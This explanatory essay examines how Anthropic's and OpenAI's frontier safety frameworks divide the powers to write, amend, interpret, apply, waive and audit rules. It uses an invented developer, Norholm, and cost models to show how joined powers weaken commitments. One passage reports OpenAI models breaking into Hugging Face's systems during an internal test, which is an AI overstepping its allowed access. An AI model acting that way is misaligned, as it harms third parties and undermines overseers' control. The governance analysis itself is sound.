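# When the same executives write, amend and apply an AI developer's safety framework

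## What is a frontier safety framework, and which powers does running one require?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI systems states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks cover a short list of severe risks, mainly AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls these frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management now in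 use inside AI companies.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed the idea earlier that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publication was voluntary at first, but a California law now requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

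### Why the rules take the form "if X, then Y"

In 2023 nobody knew whether or when a model would be able to guide an amateur through building a weapon of mass destruction. Heavy precautions on every model would have slowed useful products to guard against a danger that might be years away, but waiting for proof of the danger would have left no time to develop the precautions.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes an approach he worked on with METR. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay release, or even further development, if Y is not ready. This can suit both people who expect X soon, because they would get protections soon, and people who think X is decades away, because they have agreed to little more than some testing. Karnofsky also saw these voluntary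 promises as prototypes for regulation, and did not expect them, on their own, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

The "if" half of such a rule is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or further review. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the two levels in OpenAI's framework. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development. OpenAI first put a model, Astra, at the Critical level in September 2026. According to *Path to Astra*, it did so because Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

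Most thresholds are defined in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, while AI frameworks typically do not. A few developers, including xAI, rely on benchmark scores instead. The requirements for safeguards are also inexact. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whether the company may release a High model depends on whether it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, so somebody has to decide how much is sufficient. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that where outsiders cannot compare or audit the thresholds, a company can justify the pace it has chosen while claiming to keep much the same promises as its competitors.

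### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a company called Norholm has trained a model called Heron. Both are invented. Norholm's framework contains this sentence:

> Norholm will not release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon until expert testers have tried and failed to get that help from it.

Evaluators cannot hand Heron to a group of amateurs and see whether it helps them produce a weapon, so they use indirect tests. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer ranks several by cost. The cheap and common kind is a set of written questions meant to be easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from dangerous, but doing well shows very little about whether a model is dangerous. A laboratory trial with a harmless substitute is closer to the real task but much slower.

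Heron does well on the questions, so Norholm recruits forty volunteers with a college education and no specialist training. They practise on a harmless organism, twenty with Heron and twenty with only a search engine. Eleven of those with Heron complete the hardest step, compared with four of the others. The evaluators warn in their report that better prompting might have got better results from the model, and that some of its good answers may come from having seen similar problems in training.

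Norholm's head of safety cannot rule out that this is "substantial help", so she treats the threshold as crossed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several real developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. They applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution.

Now the "then" half applies. Norholm trains Heron to refuse dangerous biology questions, adds filters that block such requests, and hires a team of experts to try to get past both. After four weeks without success, one of the experts gets Heron to give correct answers on two of the nine steps that a weapon would require. The launch is twelve days away, but repairing the safeguards and retesting them would take eight weeks.

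On a plain reading, the sentence requires Heron to wait. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Rules can also apply at points other than public release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before outsiders get it. For simplicity, Heron's case has only one checkpoint.

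### Six tasks in one decision

Norholm's sentence did not write itself, and it cannot decide Heron's case. People had to do several separate jobs, or will have to.

*Writing* came first. Two years before Heron existed, with no launch date in view, somebody chose "novices" over "experts" and a test by hostile experts over, say, a review of documents. *Amending* means formally changing that text, so that the new wording applies from then on.

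*Applying* the framework means comparing Heron's results with the text as it stands and deciding whether the model may be released. If the testers had extracted all nine steps, the decision would have required only application. But they extracted two, and the sentence does not make clear whether two steps count as "that help". Deciding what the words mean in such a case is *interpretation*. In practice the same person often does both in the same meeting, perhaps without noticing. The distinction still matters because a ruling on meaning can carry over to the next model, unlike a finding about Heron's test results.

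*Waiving* means giving Heron permission to depart from the rule while the rule stays as it was.

The remaining power is *checking from outside* whether Norholm followed its own sentence. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, say this is hard because the people who carry out a framework know far more about what happened than anybody else, including the company's own board and most of its employees. An outside reviewer would need internal reports, interviews with staff and perhaps access to technical systems. Homewood and colleagues also separate a review of compliance, which covers whether the company did what it promised, from a review of adequacy, which covers whether the promise was any good, so Norholm could pass a compliance review even if its sentence were useless. Outside assessments of any kind are still limited,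 which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes partly to the newness of most frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standardised external audits.

A compliance reviewer also needs to know which version of the framework to measure conduct against. If Norholm rewrites its sentence the week before launch, a reviewer who arrives the week after will compare Heron with the new wording and find nothing wrong.

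### Three routes to the same launch date

Norholm's managers want to launch Heron in twelve days without another round of testing. They have three ways to do it, and Heron would be released in the same condition whichever they chose.

The executives can amend the framework. Norholm changes the end of the sentence to "until expert testers have tried, and failed, to get complete instructions from it". Two steps of nine are not complete instructions, so Heron passes, as will every later model that leaks two steps, or six. Anyone can see the change by comparing the new framework with a saved copy of the old one, or by reading the company's log of changes if it publishes one.

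They can interpret the framework without changing its words. Somebody might rule that "that help" always meant enough help to make a weapon, that two steps fall short of it, and that the testers therefore failed. Or somebody might rule that a preview for three hundred business customers is not a "release". The ruling may well be right, since no text covers every case and somebody must decide what it means when it is unclear. But an outsider who sees the same sentence as before and a model on the market cannot tell that the sentence is now being read more narrowly. Whether the ruling binds Norholm next time depends on whether anyone wrote it down.

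They can also waive the rule. Norholm accepts that the testers got the help its sentence describes and that Heron has not met the condition, but releases the model anyway for ninety days, with closer monitoring. The rule still applies in full to the next model. Of the three routes, only this one requires the company to admit, at least to itself, that the model fell short of the rule, which is presumably part of why it is unattractive.

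These powers are harder to separate in real frameworks. Karnofsky mentions "escape clauses", which let a developer stop keeping its promises if a rival that has made none is close to building more capable models. OpenAI's 2025 update contains a milder version: if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, after confirming that the risks have changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. A release under such a clause has much the same effect as a waiver, but formally it is an application of the framework, because the text provides for it. Any dispute is then about whether the rival's conduct satisfied the clause.

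A company can also interpret its framework by amending it. Anthropic's policy once defined a threshold for automated AI research by whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. A model might plausibly double productivity without doubling the pace of progress, since researchers' time is not the only thing that limits progress. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) changed the text to specify overall progress, and described the change as a clarification that left the substance of the policy much as it was. If the company had settled the question in a private meeting instead, the meaning would have been just as firm for its staff, but outsiders would not have been able to see it.

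### Who may change the rule, and who may only ask

Should the people who apply a safety framework also be able to change it? At Norholm, these people understand Heron best and know which tests were informative and which wording in the framework has proved clumsy, but they also have a launch in twelve days.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Revising a framework at that point can be sensible, because a company learns more about a threshold when a model approaches it. But that is also when anyone who wants to launch the model has the most to gain from a change of wording. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for their own revision, while only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The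 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, found that even the leading developers' fuller frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

The power to amend a framework includes proposing changes and approving them, and in most real arrangements different people hold these two powers. At Anthropic, for example, executives propose changes and the board approves them, while at OpenAI an internal group of leaders reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. A developer's managers can therefore usually propose changes to their own rules, but someone else can block those changes.

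How much protection a separate approval step gives depends on the approving body's powers. Whoever proposes a change chooses its wording and timing, and usually supplies the evidence that the approving body reads. A board has a real veto but little other power if it can only vote yes or no on a finished draft, nine days before a launch, with a memo from the people who want the launch. It is a much stronger safeguard if it can seek its own advice, send the draft back, or delay the change until after the launch.

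Enforcement power is the authority to judge whether the company has complied and to act on a breach, including by stopping a model. This power and the power to amend are joined when the same people hold a decisive part of both. Norholm's chief executive and head of safety decide whether Heron may launch. If the board passes whatever amendments they draft, the two powers are joined, even though the board casts the vote. If the board sometimes refuses, and they have to plan for that, the powers are not joined, because the two executives can enforce the rule but only propose changes to it.

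## Who holds those powers at the leading AI developers?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the twelve companies with a published framework, the chief executive has a decisive say over whether a model goes ahead. They differ more over who can change the framework. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a change to the Preparedness Framework, and the board can reverse his decision afterwards.

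OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to keep rewriting their safety frameworks. OpenAI (2023) described its first framework as a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in under five months, and that version still appears to be in force. OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, describes how the company chooses to handle the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

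### Anthropic's two decision-makers

At Anthropic, most of these powers belong to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic lists six duties for the officer, who proposes updates to the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The officer also oversees its implementation, including whether the work gets enough resources, deals with reports of noncompliance, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

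If Norholm had such an officer, one person could propose the sentence about novices, rule on whether two steps out of nine count as "that help", approve Heron's release based on that ruling, and then receive an employee's complaint that the ruling was wrong. But the officer could not put new wording into force alone.

The power to interpret is the least visible of these. The policy does not require the officer to write rulings down, publish them or report them to the board. The board would hear of a ruling if an employee who disagreed with it filed a noncompliance report, but an uncontested ruling can remain known only to the officer and the team that asked for it. The policy also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them, and it does not require the officer to be independent of the people who build and sell the models.

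The officer shares the largest decisions with the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, names co-founder Dario Amodei as chief executive. The two jointly approve each Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them.

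Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues check the draft for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They must send their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from management, but only after they have decided.

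Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. When it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the board to approve that analysis. When staff use a model internally between reports, the next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable, though by then the model may have been in use for months.

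Anthropic can apply its safety policy soon after amending it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August opens with the changes to the policy since the previous report, including new wording for the thresholds on automated AI research and on novel biological and chemical weapons. Under the policy's procedure, the two people who propose such changes also give final approval to the report that measures the models against them. Between those two steps, the board has to approve the wording.

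### What Anthropic's board and trust can stop

The board and the LTBT can veto a Risk Report only when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the RSO then need explicit agreement from both bodies to approve the report. Norholm's managers would be using marginal risk analysis if they conceded that Heron leaks two steps of a weapon recipe but argued that it adds little to the danger in the world because a rival's model already leaks five.

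This is the policy's strongest check on how the two officers apply it, and it covers the argument that a company under commercial pressure is most likely to make. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether that argument plays a major or a supporting role. Presumably the chief executive and the RSO decide, since they see the finished draft first. A report that finds the risk low in absolute terms and mentions competitors in passing needs only their two signatures.

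The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The trust can object, but its objection does not block the change. The policy names nobody else who may propose changes, although a board that wanted a stricter rule could presumably ask for a draft.

Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a rule on the day it starts to apply. The policy sets no minimum time for the directors to study a proposal and does not bar changes while a decision on a particular model is pending. Anthropic must also record the differences in a changelog, but this shows only the changes that passed. The board need not publish its reasons or say whether it ever sent a proposal back.

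The approval's independence also depends on who chooses the directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing, the trust holds a special class of shares that will let it elect a majority of the board. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives that committee no role of its own and refers only to the board as a whole.

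Management is also represented on the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on its nominating and governance committee, under an exemption from the stock exchange's usual requirement that such a committee be independent. The seven co-founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can appoint most of the directors, but the people those directors supervise could ultimately overrule it. Doing so publicly would have serious drawbacks for them, though, and unless they do, the trust can still choose directors who say no to management.

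### A power that Anthropic's board gave up

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, the board also approved the evaluations in advance. Anthropic ended this with version 2.0 in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. Staff must now argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, using whatever evidence is appropriate.

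The practical argument is a good one, because a set of written questions can go out of date within months, and a board that meets a few times a year would be approving tests that the evaluators had already abandoned. But whoever chooses the test has a lot of influence over the result. If Norholm's board had approved the volunteer trial and the score that would count as "substantial help" before Heron existed, the head of safety would have had much less left to decide when the results came in. The old arrangement gave Anthropic's directors a say before anyone knew which answer would suit the company.

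Later versions gave other powers to people outside management. In April 2026 the LTBT gained the right to demand an external review of a Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings. These powers help the trust judge what the officers have done, but they do not replace the board's control over how the company would test a model.

### Who checks Anthropic's officers?

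Staff can report suspected breaches of the company's policy, anonymously if they like. They can choose among recipients who include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, proven or not, and prompt notice of any proven report that involves a material safety risk.

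The rule about the RSO reflects the principle that people should not be the only judges of complaints against themselves. There is no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who decides on Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. The policy also includes a promise to investigate complaints but does not specify who will do so. Handling them is one of the RSO's duties, so an ordinary complaint about a misapplied rule can end up with the person who applied it.

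About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so it is narrower than the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe. A reviewer with the same assignment at Norholm could confirm that the right officer had approved Heron after reading the right report, but would not assess whether two steps of nine made Heron dangerous.

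External reviews of Risk Reports do assess the substance. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted text, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their disagreements. Anthropic must obtain a review when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not properly judge the conclusions. The company decides whether a model crosses the threshold, but it has spread the power to judge the omissions across the RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT. Any one of them can decide that the public version omits too much, even if the other three disagree.

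The reviewers cannot stop a model. They get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, normally after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. Anthropic asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days. The company calls the practice an experiment and hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust look at the report.

Employees are a further check. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report unredacted, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These measures let many people besides the officers learn how the officers applied the policy, but give none of them a vote.

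### Promises outside the amendment procedure

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but many of the company's plans for safeguards are now in other documents. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment and protection against misuse. The company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will "strive" not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The policy does not name anyone who must approve a change to the Roadmap.

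One goal has already gone from adoption to removal. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards, that would match everything participants in its public reward programme could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with reward programmes it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. It removed the goal from the Roadmap on 19 October. There is no sign that Anthropic weakened the goal, but the company set it, measured its own progress and decided when it was done, with publication as the main check.

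Similarly, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to follow that description or to track noteworthy departures and disclose them, usually in the next report. The policy has no clause called a waiver, and this is the closest thing to one. Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

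At OpenAI, a decision about a model starts with the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Staff send it the test results in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the group assesses whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

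Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept or reject a recommendation, and can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework.

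OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Turnover brings in people who have not defended earlier rulings, but a member who recommends against a launch may depend on leaders who wanted it for another term. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, subject to limits on sensitive material. Anthropic makes no such promise about the RSO's rulings.

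The SAG seems to hold one power independently of leadership. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes "the final determination". If Norholm had this rule, the group would decide whether the framework applied to a preview for three hundred business customers. The SAG's hold on this power is still slightly uncertain, because another clause gives leadership "all final decisions" without listing exceptions.

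Changes to the framework follow the same path as decisions about models. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the "standard decision-making process", which ends with the chief executive. The framework does not specify who may propose a change, and it does not require a board vote before one takes effect. On paper, then, OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on both what the framework requires and whether a model meets it, subject to the board's right to intervene.

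This arrangement also makes a waiver hard to recognise. Suppose the SAG finds Heron's safeguards insufficient and the chief executive releases the model anyway. He would be applying the rule if he had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but waiving it if he had agreed with the group and accepted the risk. The framework has one procedure for both, and the release would look the same to outsiders.

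OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on arguments about competitors. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own, but it must confirm the release, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are more specific than anything in Anthropic's clause, but OpenAI's framework does not require anyone beyond the usual decision-makers to agree that the company has met them. Anthropic needs the consent of its board and its trust before it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors.

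### What OpenAI's board can reverse

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left the committee later that year, which mattered because it reviews decisions that the framework assigns to him. OpenAI (2025) says the committee's work includes overseeing major model releases.

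The committee can see the company's processes, review decisions, and demand reports from leadership. The full board holds the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. If the committee disagreed with a launch, it would have to persuade the other directors, unless the board had given it further powers elsewhere.

Reversal is also weaker than prior approval when harm can happen quickly. If Norholm's board reverses Heron's release after three weeks, it can shut the service down, but it cannot retrieve the instructions that users have copied by then. Reversing an amendment is easier because the board can restore the old text, although models released under the new text may already be in use. In both cases the directors must first learn of the decision, and the framework promises them "visibility into processes" without requiring that every decision go to them.

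In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. It said that once its review was complete, it would discuss the incident with both the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) under the Preparedness Framework. The SSC is the only one of the two bodies that sits outside management.

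Employees can report suspected violations through OpenAI's general policy for raising concerns. The company promises to investigate, but the framework does not say who will do so or where a complaint about the chief executive should go. Outside experts may test models and safeguards when OpenAI decides a deployment warrants it, and outside auditors examine its security controls. The framework does not provide for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures.

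### A second framework with a different procedure

The newer Frontier Governance Framework overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but sets lower thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars in losses, from a single incident.

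OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose changes to its safety framework. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Proposals from the people who run the safety programme therefore go through a department that has legal duties in mind, although that department works for the same chief executive.

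The section headed "Update and approval process" does not specify who approves updates. The company must have material updates "presented" to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, its European subsidiary, "for oversight". Both bodies can ask questions and perhaps raise concerns, but being presented with an update does not give them a vote on it. The document also does not specify who decides whether an update is material. The legal department probably makes that decision, and if so, it also determines which changes the directors must see.

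OpenAI has to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days of making them. A changed rule could therefore govern a launch before anyone outside the company has read it. Anthropic's policy avoids this by requiring publication no later than the date a change takes effect, but Anthropic promises only to record the differences, not to justify them.

The company also assesses the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not adhered to the European rules, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct this and update the framework "as appropriate". Combining these steps can make sense, because a failure may well reveal a badly written rule. It also lets the company use the same process to find a breach and to rewrite the text it breached.

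Because OpenAI has two documents, changing a limit may take more than one amendment. Both describe the highest level of cyber capability in almost identical words. If the chief executive changed that description in the Preparedness Framework, the old one would remain in the other document until somebody changed it through the legal department's process. Likewise, changing the other document would leave the description in the Preparedness Framework as it was. Only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

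### Has OpenAI adopted its new rules?

OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company "will evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together, but gave no date and did not say who would approve the new text.

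OpenAI had already changed some of its rules in practice. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. This gives on-call staff a limited power to stop work, which the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does not mention.

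On 18 November OpenAI published a further set of safeguards, divided into research, internal deployment and external deployment. One of them stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have issued a new version of the Preparedness Framework with these measures, and it seems not to have adopted the promised revision by late November.

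In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it had not done so when it placed Astra at that level in September 2026. The framework also does not specify who decides what safeguards a Critical model needs. By default, that decision too would go from the SAG to the chief executive.

### The powers side by side

"Not stated" means that the document names nobody for the task.

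| Task | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Chief executive and RSO | Not stated; the SAG reviews proposals | SAG, five named officers or executive leadership |
| Approve a change | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Chief executive or designate; the board may reverse | Not stated; the SSC and the Irish subsidiary's board see material changes |
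| Interpret the text | RSO | SAG on which models the framework covers; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| Apply it to a model | RSO for individual decisions; chief executive and RSO for Risk Reports; board and LTBT must also agree if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or designate, on the SAG's recommendation | As in the Preparedness Framework |
| Check compliance | RSO and other recipients of staff reports; board through quarterly updates; outside reviewer of procedure about once a year | SAG inside the company; SSC and board above it | Legal and compliance staff; SSC; for Europe, the Irish subsidiary's board |

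## What changes when the same people can judge compliance and amend the rules?

Norholm's managers are due to launch in twelve days, but their model leaks two of nine steps, and on a plain reading their framework requires them to wait. If they could only apply the framework, they might read it generously, but someone else would control the text and could tighten it. They might loosen the wording if their only role were to draft it, but a separate official would decide whether Heron met the framework, and would use the old wording until the new wording took effect.

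People who both judge compliance and amend the rules know the test results when they choose the wording. Norholm's managers have read the testers' report, so they can tell whether "complete instructions" would let Heron through. They can also choose between judging Heron compliant and amending the rule, based on which causes them less trouble, so the rule's strength depends on how difficult each option is for them.

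### The cheapest way out

The invented scores below show how bad each option is from the managers' own point of view, and only their order matters. Complying scores 100, because it means missing the launch and paying for eight weeks of repairs and retests. An open breach scores 150, because it brings resignations, bad press and perhaps trouble with a regulator. Amending the framework scores 20, for some drafting and a little criticism from outsiders who compare versions. Interpreting it loosely scores 30, because the head of safety has to defend a ruling that some of her colleagues think is wrong. A waiver scores 60, because the managers must admit that Heron fell short.

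A rule binds people only if complying costs them less than every way out:

> cost of complying < the lowest of the costs of amending, interpreting, waiving and breaching

At Norholm the lowest is 20, so the rule does not constrain the managers. They change the sentence, launch Heron and still comply fully with their framework.

Making the framework harder to amend does not ensure compliance if managers can still rely on loose interpretations or waivers. Suppose Norholm requires an outside body to consent to amendments, which raises the cost of amending to 120. Complying costs 100 in every row of this table, so the managers would now rather comply than amend. But they can avoid both, because a loose interpretation still costs 30. If Norholm also prevents loose interpretation, they can turn to a waiver.

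| What Norholm has made harder | Amend | Interpret | Waive | Breach | The managers' cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30 | 60 | 150 | Amend |
| Amendment | 120 | 30 | 60 | 150 | Interpret |
| Amendment and interpretation | 120 | 120 | 60 | 150 | Waive |
| Amendment, interpretation and waiver | 120 | 120 | 120 | 150 | Comply |

Stopping at the second row could leave outsiders worse off than before, because a private ruling on compliance is harder for them to spot than a change to the framework's text.

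No procedure can make a rule binding under every level of pressure, and even the result in the last row holds only if the pressure does not rise. If a rival announces a similar model and the figure for waiting rises to 130, the managers will again take one of the exits at 120.

Combining the powers matters in this model because it reduces the drawbacks of several options at once. A loose ruling is riskier for the person who makes it when somebody else can respond by making the text clearer. An amendment achieves less when a separate official will judge whether the AI model complies with it. The figure of 150 for a breach also depends on somebody calling it a breach, and if only the managers can do that, the real figure may be much lower. The managers can even use one power as leverage for another, by telling a hesitant board that if it refuses the new wording, they will interpret the old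 wording to the same effect.

### Why a revisable rule weakens before anyone revises it

The cost of complying depends partly on what people did months earlier, when they were guessing whether the rule would hold, but the table treats that cost as fixed. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) shows how such guesses can undermine a good plan even if nobody is careless or dishonest.

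"Rules Rather than Discretion", a 1977 paper by Kydland and Prescott, gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once houses are built, its best choice is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people were sure that the government would never build the levees, they would stay away. Instead, they expect it to protect any houses that exist, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Each decision is sensible at the time, but together they produce the outcome the government wanted to avoid.

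The formal argument needs only two periods. Call the policy that the government will choose later π₂, what people do now x₁, and the total benefit to society S. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given, because it has already happened. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would also count this:

> (effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S, both directly and through people's later decisions)

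Deciding later is as good as committing in advance only if one of those two effects is zero. Otherwise the government will want to abandon the best plan when the time comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Engineers at Norholm plan their schedule around whether they expect the rule to hold, much as people decide whether to build on a flood plain by whether they expect to be protected later. A team that believes no model will launch until testers have failed to get past its safeguards will start on the safeguards in the spring and book the testers early. A team that expects the managers to get around the rule will put the same people on product features. Twelve days before launch, the second team has no safeguards ready, and a delay is very expensive. By then, loosening the rule may be the best choice for the company. But if everyone had known in the spring that the managers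 could not loosen it, the delay would have cost much less, perhaps 15 instead of 100.

Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expect. The government is therefore tempted to create surprise inflation, but people anticipate this, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. A developer could face a similar problem. If customers, regulators and rivals expect it to soften its framework whenever a launch is at stake, they will discount its promises from the start, and the company will pay for testing and paperwork without gaining much trust.

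The two economists wrote that policymakers should not have discretion, but that the reason "is not that they are stupid or evil", or that they are short-sighted. Even if Norholm's managers were honest, far-sighted and right about Heron, the expectation that they will judge each case on its merits would still delay the safeguards.

Their remedy was to choose simple rules, so that everybody can see when someone departs from them, and to make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. One possibility they suggested was for Congress to legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years.

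That remedy does not carry over easily to AI. The formal argument assumes that everyone agrees on the goal and that policymakers know what their actions will do, but the people who write a safety framework are guessing at both the danger and the best way to test for it. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in under five months, and with a two-year delay the first would not yet have taken effect. The exception for emergencies also brings back the original problem, because whoever can declare an emergency can waive the rule.

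### When a rule deserves to change

Some amendments correct real mistakes, although all the changes described so far have been ways to escape a rule. Suppose that the two steps Heron leaked appear in every undergraduate textbook. Norholm's rule would then be too strict, and an eight-week delay would protect nobody.

A second small model can include this kind of learning. It counts costs and benefits to everybody, and not just to the managers. Changing a mistaken rule gains 50, while weakening a sound but inconvenient one loses 200. Let p be the share of proposed changes that are good. Under joined powers every proposal goes through, so the average result per proposal is:

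> 50p − 200(1 − p) = 250p − 200

A separate approver passes 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, and the extra step costs 5 in delay each time:

> (0.8 × 50p) − (0.2 × 200(1 − p)) − 5 = 80p − 45

On these figures, letting the executives approve their own proposals does better than separation only if p, the share of their proposals that are good, is above 155/170, or about 0.91.

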